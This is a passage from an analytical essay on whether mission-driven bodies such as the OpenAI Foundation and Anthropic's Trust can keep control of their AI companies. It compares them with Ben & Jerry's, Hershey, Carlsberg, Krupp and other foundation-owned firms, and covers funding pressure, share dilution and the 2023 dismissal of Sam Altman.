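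Their third step is less secure, because the OpenAI Foundation also profits from OpenAI. Besides its stake of about 26%, it has a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. If releasing a risky model added $10 billion to OpenAI's value, the Foundation's stake would gain about $2.6 billion, which it could spend on curing diseases. A director who wanted to approve the release could sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

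Fried and Reiter acknowledge this incentive but treat it as marginal. Eldar and Ørberg give more weight to the stake, which they see as part of OpenAI's shift from a mission company towards an income company. The charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. Since the Foundation is a shareholder, this rule should exclude the argument about curing diseases, but it is hard to police what directors have in mind when they vote. The stake will probably make clashes with investors rarer, partly by making the Foundation less willing to defend its mission when doing so is expensive.

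Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company that might tempt them to favor profit. However, Fried and Reiter note that the Trust's purposes include shareholders' financial interests as well as the public benefit, so the trustees never have to ignore profit, even in decisions about safety.

Bosch and the Guardian add less to the comparison than their fame suggests, because neither has comparable outside investors.

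| | No comparable outside investors | Outside investors who want a return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Profits pay for a separate purpose** | Bosch | Hershey, Novo Nordisk |
| **The business itself carries out the mission** | The Guardian | Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI, Anthropic |

When the Scott Trust accepts losses for the sake of the Guardian's journalism, it spends its own money, so no outside investors can complain. Bosch's voting trust can also take a long view without pressure from the stock market. Both are good examples of patience, but they cannot show how a mission survives when investors are losing money because of it. Fried and Reiter use an ice-cream company to examine that situation.

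### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the brand. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. In 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the whole company and accepted an unusual board to close the deal.

Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They controlled charitable giving and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of everything else, including finance and operations. It also appointed the chief executive,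 to whom all the staff ultimately reported.

For about twenty years the two sides kept their quarrels private. The directors sometimes considered suing, but they also had successes. By their account, they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever agreed to keep it open.

The break between Unilever and the independent directors came over sales in territories that Israel captured in 1967. Avi Zinger, a local businessman, had made Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s and sold it both there and in the territories. In July 2021 the independent directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided, despite Unilever's objections, that sales in the territories had to end. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

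The announcement added that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had inserted that statement against the directors' wishes, and they publicly disowned it. The plan also seemed unlikely to work, because Israeli law does not let a company refuse to sell in one area while selling in another.

The licence decision cost Unilever heavily, though it is difficult to say how much. Fried and Reiter report that its shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a very short period. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The decision cannot account for all of this. Unilever also published disappointing results in July 2021 and warned about rising commodity costs, and the following winter it failed to buy GSK's consumer health business. Its chief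 executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after all of these setbacks.

Some of the damage was easier to attribute to the boycott. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the shares. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had advised Jope to end the boycott, joined Unilever's board.

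In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end his temporary licence, and he now owned the business outright. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

The directors sued and won a settlement in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. But Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and suppressed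 the company's posts about Israel.

Unilever got rid of the problem in December 2025 by separating its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum set a nine-year limit on directors' service, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

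On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of the former directors' case (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Some claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*), so the dispute continues.

The two sides are no closer outside court. In June Cohen told reporters that Magnum was destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's remained a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026). In July the charity that Ben & Jerry's funds warned that its operations were at risk unless Magnum restored its funding, and Magnum said it was firmly committed to paying, according to Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's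 Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026). In September Magnum accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### Did the directors have too much power?

Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a warning against boards that can override investors. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) But the directors failed largely because they could not override Unilever on what mattered. Unilever controlled the chief executive and the money, and could give Zinger what he needed without their consent. A stronger board might have cost investors even more, but it would probably have got its way on the licence. This limits the comparison with the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director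 of its company.

One licence is also a narrow basis for judging two decades of work. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, studied the same company and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She found that the make-up of the independent board had been "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the mission, and far more effective than Unilever's contractual promises. She wrote before Magnum emptied the board. She may still be right about which safeguard works better, but the directors' seats now look only as secure as the company's bylaws.

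Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the mission the directors were supposed to protect, a point that seems more relevant to AI. The company's founding documents listed 11 priorities, such as sustainable farming and charitable giving, and described the mission as nonpartisan. If Fried and Reiter are right, the directors stretched a fairly specific mission to cover one of the world's most divisive conflicts, and for years nobody could remove them for it. OpenAI's goal of AI that "benefits all of humanity" is much vaguer, so its future directors would have even more room to reinterpret it.

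### How much can three companies prove?

As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined outside investors with a self-appointed board whose mission conflicts sharply with those investors' interests. The arrangement has publicly broken down at two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But three companies are too few to establish a failure rate, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's more or less worked for twenty years before it failed. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such boards always fail.

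The number three also depends on how sharp a conflict has to be. Eldar and Ørberg list other mission companies with outside investors:

- **Cafédirect**, a British fair-trade coffee company, has public shareholders. A nonprofit holds a special share that lets it veto changes to the mission.
- **Triodos Bank**, an ethical bank in the Netherlands, sells investors certificates that carry a financial return. A foundation keeps the voting shares.
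- **Better Society Capital**, a British social investment company, counts several large banks among its shareholders. A nonprofit holds 80% of its votes, and the company can pay out no more than half of its cumulative profits.

Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that investors in fair-trade coffee do not expect to get rich, so they have less to fight about. But this suggests that a company can take outside investment and keep its mission if it chooses investors who will accept lower returns.

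OpenAI once capped its investors' returns. In its investment documents, it warned them that the mission came before profit and told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". It removed the cap in 2025, when it wanted far more capital than investors were likely to provide on those terms.

Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect comparison for an AI developer because it was a small part of a huge company. Its directors could cost their only shareholder far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. A shareholder in OpenAI or Anthropic can lose the whole investment, but a quarrel over the mission is less likely to damage the rest of that shareholder's business.

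The argument about Hershey and Novo Nordisk still holds, because it depends on the purposes of the controlling bodies and not on what happened at Ben & Jerry's. The three cases show that a conflict between mission and investors can become ruinous, but they give little idea of how often it will.

### Will mission boards do too much or too little?

Most critics of mission boards worry that the boards will give way to pressure for profit, the opposite of Fried and Reiter's concern. Fried and Reiter summarise "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, as concluding that a slide towards profit may be inevitable, partly because employees who own shares will press for it. They also cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in 2023 that even creative structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive at a company that needs so much cash. Tallarita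 later added that state attorneys general are too busy and short-staffed to police charities well.

Eldar and Ørberg share this worry and interpret Altman's return to OpenAI as a mission board yielding to Microsoft, a minority investor. Fried and Reiter see the same events as a board going too far. They can both be right, because a board can make a reckless decision and also be too weak to carry it out. Much the same happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the directors started a major dispute and lost.

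The two pairs of scholars recommend conflicting remedies. Fried and Reiter favour a shareholder override, which would restrain a reckless board but make a timid one more timid. Eldar and Ørberg want the board to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company. They also want public authorities to supervise the board, because private certifiers would struggle to verify something as hard to measure as responsible AI development.

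For the next few years, OpenAI's board seems more likely to do too little than too much, and Fried and Reiter largely agree. They doubt that the current directors will endanger investors as their predecessors did. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors partly because they would behave differently. Competitors have caught up, so OpenAI would achieve less by holding back alone, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company.

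Their fear of boards that do too much is reasonable, and it is mainly about the long run. Nobody in 2000 expected the directors of an ice-cream company to fight its owner over Israel, and nobody can know who will sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board in twenty years. But an override adopted now would take effect while the pressures on the board already favour profit. It would also protect people who chose to buy shares in a company with a declared mission, whereas a board that does too little could harm people who made no such choice.

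## Can a foundation keep control while its company raises hundreds of billions of dollars?

A foundation can keep formal control of a company no matter how much the company raises, as long as its right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged this through special shares. But a company that cannot pay its bills without new funding has to satisfy whoever might provide it, and funders can ask for changes they could never win in a shareholder vote. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made as much as half of a $40 billion investment conditional on a change to OpenAI's corporate form. The older foundation-owned companies seldom faced such demands because they paid for most of their growth themselves.

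### How the older companies paid for growth

Bosch does not sell shares to the public. It expands with the profit left after dividends and with moderate borrowing. In 2024 it agreed to its largest acquisition, a heating and cooling business, for about $8 billion. With annual sales of around €90 billion, Bosch could afford this without a new shareholder. Hershey has public shareholders but has long paid for its expansion mainly with income from chocolate sales and ordinary debt.

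Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation was rich enough to help the company grow. The company built most of its factories with money from selling drugs. When it ran short of capacity in 2024, it bought three more plants for $11 billion from Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company, which had just taken over the manufacturer Catalent.

The Guardian often loses money and has relied on returns from an endowment to help cover its losses. In 2014 its parent company sold its remaining stake in the business behind Auto Trader, a car-sales website, for about £600 million. The endowment has been worth about £1.3 billion in recent years.

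None of these companies had to raise money from outsiders to secure its future. That fits the wider research, which finds that foundation-owned firms borrow less than others and tend to grow more slowly.

### Money raised, spent and promised

Headlines about AI finance often mix up what developers have raised, what they have spent and what they have committed to spend. The commitments matter most to a controlling body because they determine when the company will need to raise money again.

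OpenAI has raised at least $174 billion since the spring of 2025. SoftBank and its co-investors provided $41 billion in 2025. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank then agreed to invest a combined $110 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and the round reached $122 billion in March. In November investors invested another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

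By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its November listing. That includes a $65 billion round in May, which Anthropic (2026) announced at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that buyers in the listing paid about $81 billion for 980 million shares. Existing shareholders sold 24 million of those, so Anthropic received $79.4 billion before fees.

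The two companies have used their investors' money at very different rates. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. When Anthropic filed for its listing, it still had most of the money it had raised. Mowshowitz puts its reserves at $131 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $122 billion. On either figure, Anthropic had used less than $20 billion of outside money to cover spending beyond its revenue.

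Anthropic has signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it must pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

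Deutscher reports that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July. In a presentation that month, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, including spending it had not yet contracted for, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). It expected its total outgoings over the period to exceed its income by $278 billion. This shortfall is smaller than the compute bill because OpenAI expects revenue to grow to $350 billion a year by 2030 and because partners are financing much of the construction.

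| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Raised** | At least $174 billion since spring 2025 | About $220 billion in all, including the listing |
| **Spent** | $34 billion in 2025, against $13 billion of revenue | Less than $20 billion of outside money by October 2026 |
| **Promised** | More than $665 billion | $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030 |

These sums are far outside the older companies' experience. At the rate Anthropic must pay over the coming year, the Guardian's endowment would cover little more than a week, and the amount Bosch paid for its largest acquisition would cover about six weeks.

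Anthropic's obligations for the next 12 months slightly exceed its annualized revenue of $68 billion, based on sales of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its obligations then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic can meet them if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but not if it stays flat.

OpenAI's position is tighter. It raised $133 billion in 2026 towards a projected shortfall of $278 billion, which leaves about $145 billion to find by 2030, less whatever cash it held at the start of 2026. By its own forecast, OpenAI will have to go back to investors or lenders.

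### Why dilution does not end control

Suppose a foundation owns 26% of a company, and the company issues new shares to others equal to 10% of the enlarged total. The foundation's stake falls to 90% of what it was. After three such rounds, it owns 26% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 19%.

OpenAI's actual rounds have had a similar effect. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, its valuation including the new money was $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), so the new investors received about 14% of the company. If the OpenAI Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell from 26% to roughly 22%, and the $11 billion raised in November hardly changed it. Raising the remaining $145 billion at the November valuation would reduce the stake to about 20%. These estimates leave out shares that OpenAI issues to its staff and the Foundation's rights to more shares.

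The Foundation could not realistically have kept its percentage by buying shares in the March round. It would have had to buy 26% of the round, at a cost of almost $32 billion. It had entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the charity's tax filing. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI.

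Dilution has not made the Foundation poorer, however. Its equity was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and 22% of a company worth $1.25 trillion is about $275 billion. Each funding round shrinks the Foundation's percentage, but its stake can still gain value if the company does, so it has a financial reason to welcome new funding.

At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, high-vote shares slow the effect of dilution on control. If a foundation owns a fraction *s* of the equity, all in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, its share of the votes is:

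*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

A foundation with 28% of the equity and ten votes a share, against one vote for each other share, has 2.8 / (2.8 + 0.72), or about 80%, of the votes. It keeps a majority as long as its own votes outnumber everyone else's. If it holds a fraction *s* of the equity and has *k* votes a share, this requires *ks* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1 / (*k* + 1). At ten votes a share, the foundation therefore keeps its majority until its stake falls to about 9%.

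The table applies this to repeated funding rounds that each sell 10% of the company in ordinary one-vote shares. It compares a foundation protected by high-vote shares with the OpenAI Foundation, whose right to appoint directors comes from a separate share.

| Rounds | High-vote foundation's equity | Its share of votes | OpenAI Foundation's equity | Directors it appoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
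| 0 | 28% | 80% | 26% | All |
| 3 | 20% | 72% | 19% | All |
| 5 | 17% | 66% | 15% | All |
| 10 | 10% | 52% | 9% | All |
| 11 | 9% | 49% | 8% | All |

High-vote shares give a foundation's control strong but limited protection. A foundation that began like Hershey's trust would lose its voting majority in the eleventh funding round, while the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint every director at that point.

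Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, the OpenAI Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of stock called Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's class of the same name). The Foundation holds its 26% stake separately, as ordinary stock, so it could sell the whole stake and still control the board (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Anthropic's Trust has no stake to dilute, so new share sales don't affect its right to elect directors.

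The AI developers are therefore better protected against dilution than Hershey or Novo Nordisk, and the main risk is not that new investors will gradually vote the mission bodies out of power. But the California agreement leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock to the OpenAI Foundation's board. A board that needs money might have reasons to surrender the stock, even though nobody can take it away by buying more of OpenAI.

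### What a funder can ask for

Investors have the most power over a company before they pay for their shares, because they can still refuse. If the company has already signed contracts that its revenue won't cover, its board may have to choose between accepting the investors' terms and running short of cash. After investors have paid, they have only the rights that come with their shares, and those rights are weak at OpenAI and Anthropic.

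Fried and Reiter list the pressures that critics expect mission boards to give in to, starting with the need to raise funds. They cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes in a 2025 working paper that venture capitalists can use staged financing to push a company to give safety a lower priority. In staged financing, an investor promises a large sum but pays it in instalments, and each instalment may depend on the company doing something first.

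On 31 March 2025, SoftBank committed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, some of which would come from co-investors. According to Verdict, OpenAI had to convert to a for-profit structure before the end of the year. If it didn't, SoftBank's investment would reportedly fall to $20 billion.

SoftBank paid OpenAI a first instalment of $7.5 billion in April. Later in the year its board approved a second instalment of $22.5 billion, on the condition that OpenAI complete a restructuring that would make a public listing possible, according to Muppidi's *SoftBank Greenlights Remaining $22.5 Billion of OpenAI Investment*. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank paid the second instalment on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, and ended up with about 11% of the company. TechInformed reports that co-investors added $11 billion,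 which brought the total to $41 billion.

The $20 billion at risk was almost as large as the $21 billion gap between OpenAI's spending and its revenue that year. OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere, but probably not quickly or on equally good terms. SoftBank's leverage came from the money it had not yet paid, since its 11% stake was too small to outvote the other shareholders and change the company's form.

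SoftBank's condition set a deadline for a restructuring that OpenAI already wanted, and made it expensive to back out. OpenAI had announced its plan three months before SoftBank made its commitment. It also needed to settle with Microsoft, whose 2019 partnership had restricted OpenAI's ability to raise capital. Fortune reported that the October agreement lifted that restriction.

SoftBank's condition also did not end the charity's control. SoftBank still paid after OpenAI agreed in May to leave the charity in charge. Investors then agreed to put in far more money even though the Foundation could appoint every director. This is good evidence that large funders will accept control by a mission-driven body if they expect the company to grow and their returns are uncapped.

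The charity might have lost control of OpenAI if the attorneys general had not insisted that it keep it. OpenAI's original plan would presumably also have met SoftBank's condition, since SoftBank did not need the charity to stay in control. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same power over a restructuring of its controlling body.

OpenAI's latest funding round shows that investors can hold back without demanding anything about governance. The company sought $20 billion but had raised only about $11 billion by early December, and it extended the round (Pritchard 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*). Pritchard attributes the delay to the price, which investors can now check against Anthropic's published accounts. If OpenAI doesn't want to lower its price, it could offer investors better terms instead, which could include changes to its governance.

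### Four foundations whose companies needed capital

Some foundation-owned companies have needed a lot of outside money, and their experience is a better guide than that of Bosch or the Guardian.

The Krupp foundation is the clearest case of a controlling owner losing its majority. It inherited all of Krupp, a German steel and engineering company, after the last private owner died in 1967. Iran bought about a quarter of the business in the 1970s, when Krupp needed capital. Krupp's merger with its rival Thyssen in 1999 left the foundation with a minority stake in a much larger company, ThyssenKrupp. The foundation later raised its stake to just over 25%, enough under German law to block a merger or a change in the company's purpose.

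ThyssenKrupp then lost billions on steelworks in Brazil and Alabama. In December 2013 it sold about €880 million of new shares to repair its finances. The foundation, its main shareholder, relied on ThyssenKrupp's dividends. The company had stopped paying them because of its losses, so the foundation did not have the cash to buy any of the new shares. The foundation's stake fell to about 23%, below the level that guaranteed it a veto, and another share issue in 2017 reduced it to about 21%.

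The OpenAI Foundation has the same weakness, since nearly all its wealth is in one company. But Krupp's foundation had no special share, so its influence depended on the percentage it owned. Its case is therefore a warning about relying on ordinary shares more than about foundations with a special right to appoint directors.

Carlsberg shows how a foundation can let its company raise new capital and still keep control. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to own at least 51% of the brewer's shares, which limited how many new shares the company could issue. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter to require only a quarter of the equity and 51% of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle for £7.8 billion, and Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares, roughly $6 billion, to help pay for its part. The foundation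 ended up with about 30% of the equity and three-quarters of the votes.

Carlsberg's foundation gave up its majority of the equity, which mattered little to its control, and kept the votes. This went well for the foundation, which still controls the brewer, but it also shows that a rule in a charter may last only until an attractive deal requires a different one. OpenAI similarly let its charity's economic claim shrink while keeping the charity's power to appoint directors. A later board facing larger costs might reconsider that power too.

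Maersk, the Danish shipping group, needs money for ships, which can cost close to $200 million each. Its controlling foundation holds about 42% of the equity and just over half of the votes through a holding company. Maersk also has non-voting shares and could issue more of them without reducing the foundation's share of the votes, whereas even a small sale of voting shares might end the foundation's majority. Ships also make borrowing easier, because a lender can seize and sell a ship if the owner doesn't pay. When an AI developer rents data-centre capacity, it has no such asset to offer.

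India's Tata group raises money through its operating companies. Charitable trusts own about 66% of Tata Sons, the unlisted holding company, which owns controlling stakes in listed businesses that sell shares and borrow on their own account. Tata Steel, for example, took on heavy debt to buy the Anglo-Dutch steelmaker Corus for about £6.2 billion in 2007. Tata Sons owns roughly a third of Tata Steel, so the trusts' indirect interest in it is only about 22%. New investors in Tata Steel don't dilute the trusts' stake in Tata Sons.

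AI developers already do something like this when partners pay for data centres and rent them to the developers. The company that the foundation controls avoids the upfront cost, but its partners then own the data centres it needs in order to operate.

A foundation can keep control of a company that needs a lot of capital. The foundations behind Carlsberg, Maersk and Tata did so by separating voting control from financial ownership. All three companies were established businesses with profits or assets when they raised money, whereas Krupp's foundation lost its veto when its company had to raise money after heavy losses. Four cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that whether a foundation keeps control depends more on the company's financial strength when it sells shares than on the amount it raises.

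The amounts limit the comparison, though. OpenAI's funding round in March was about 20 times as large as Carlsberg's share sale. Carlsberg could also have decided not to buy Scottish & Newcastle and kept selling beer. An AI developer that stops buying compute may soon have an inferior product, so it is harder for its controlling body to refuse a funder's terms and accept slower growth.

### Does Anthropic's listing ease the pressure?

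The best reply to the argument that funders will end up in charge is that Anthropic generates spare cash, which few companies growing that fast do. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. After spending $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets, it had about $3.45 billion left.

The third quarter looked worse, with an operating loss of $567 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

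The listing also raised a large sum with little dilution. At $83 a share, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the new shares made up a little over 5% of it. Together with its earlier reserves, the proceeds gave Anthropic more than $200 billion. EconoTimes reported plans for a separate $26 billion placement alongside the offering.

That much cash would let the Trust's directors be cautious. Suppose they held back a new model and Anthropic lost half its revenue for six months. At the third quarter's level of sales, that would cost about $17 billion, less than a tenth of its reserves. Anthropic would not need new funding for some time, so no funder could use the loss to dictate terms. A controlling body that wants its company to be able to refuse funders' terms should therefore want it to hold a large cash reserve.

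Anthropic seems unlikely to run out of cash in the next two years, although Ortutay expects its spending plans to use up the money quickly if it cannot raise more soon. Even with no revenue, $200 billion would cover its compute obligations for roughly two years, though it would leave nothing for salaries. Dario Amodei has also said that Anthropic plans its commitments around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

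Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason to doubt that the Trust can keep control. Anthropic cannot cancel much of this spending, so its contracts may come to put the same pressure on it that funders once did. A long delay in releasing models would cut revenue while the bills kept rising, and by 2029 or 2030 the present reserve could be gone. Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt is small compared with these commitments, but it may want to borrow more, and lenders can set conditions, as SoftBank did. The listing has given the Trust more time, but how much depends on how much more compute Anthropic agrees to buy.

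Public shareholders in Anthropic cannot make the kind of demand that SoftBank made of OpenAI. SoftBank could negotiate directly because it could withhold a very large payment, whereas Anthropic has already received the money from its thousands of separate shareholders. They also cannot outvote the founders if the founders vote together. An activist investor who bought a few per cent of the company would gain publicity but no seat on the board.

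Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how the directors of a listed public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests, if they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's size, $2 million is a tiny holding, so many investors would qualify. But courts give wide discretion to directors who are informed and have no personal stake in the decision, so a lawsuit would be more likely to embarrass the board than to overturn a considered decision to delay a model.

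Investors influence the company mainly through the share price. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans no dividends, so its shareholders can profit only if the price rises. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares and will probably want to sell more shares. If the price fell by 10% after a delayed release, investors would lose about $150 billion, many times the revenue a short delay would cost. The company would have just as much cash, but the founders and employees, who can overrule the Trust, would be poorer.

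Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus already shows an effort to please investors. He reads it as playing down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic looks as normal as possible. This is one reader's judgement of a document that lawyers wrote mainly to avoid lawsuits, and it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a crisis. Still, if a company never mentions an expensive commitment when it sells shares, it will find that commitment harder to honour later, because shareholders can complain that nobody warned them.

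OpenAI may face the same problem when it lists its shares, which it plans to do in 2027. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses how the Foundation's control could hurt investors. Clear warnings would protect the mission in one respect, since people who bought shares anyway could hardly object when the Foundation used its power. But the warnings would probably also lower the price buyers would pay, and the Foundation's directors would then have to decide how much money to give up to keep the Foundation in control of OpenAI.

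## Can a board dismiss a chief executive whom the staff would follow?

A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff would leave too and the company could not do without them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The older foundation-owned companies are much less exposed to such a threat because they would keep their factories, brands and patents if their staff left.

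### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's charity had six directors at the time. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair, ran the business, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work there. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

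They told Altman by video call at noon the next day, a Friday. They also removed Brockman as chair and wanted him to stay as president, but he resigned within hours. Their public statement said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, heard the news only minutes before everyone else. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that a director should have contacted him first, and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

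The directors lost control of events over the weekend, as Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting it collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed this exchange under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that this was not such a case.

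The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors being more supportive. By his account, the talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. It also assured OpenAI's employees that the group had a job for every one of them.

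In their letter, published on Monday 20 November, the staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Fried and Reiter report that 700 of 770 employees signed. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, give an earlier count of nearly 670 out of 700, and Field says the total passed 750. All three counts put support above 90%.

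Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had signed the document dismissing Altman four days earlier, also signed. He later testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

The two sides announced a settlement late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

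The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and the new board commissioned an outside review of the dismissal. But by March 2024 Altman was back on the board, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left it.

### Was the dismissal about safety or trust?

Stokel-Walker reports that the outside review, by the law firm WilmerHale, found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the law firm had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

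Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, went to trial in the spring of 2026. Jurors heard testimony from most of the people involved in the dismissal, and much of it supported the review. Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati, who supplied most of the memo's screenshots, said her own concerns were "completely management related".

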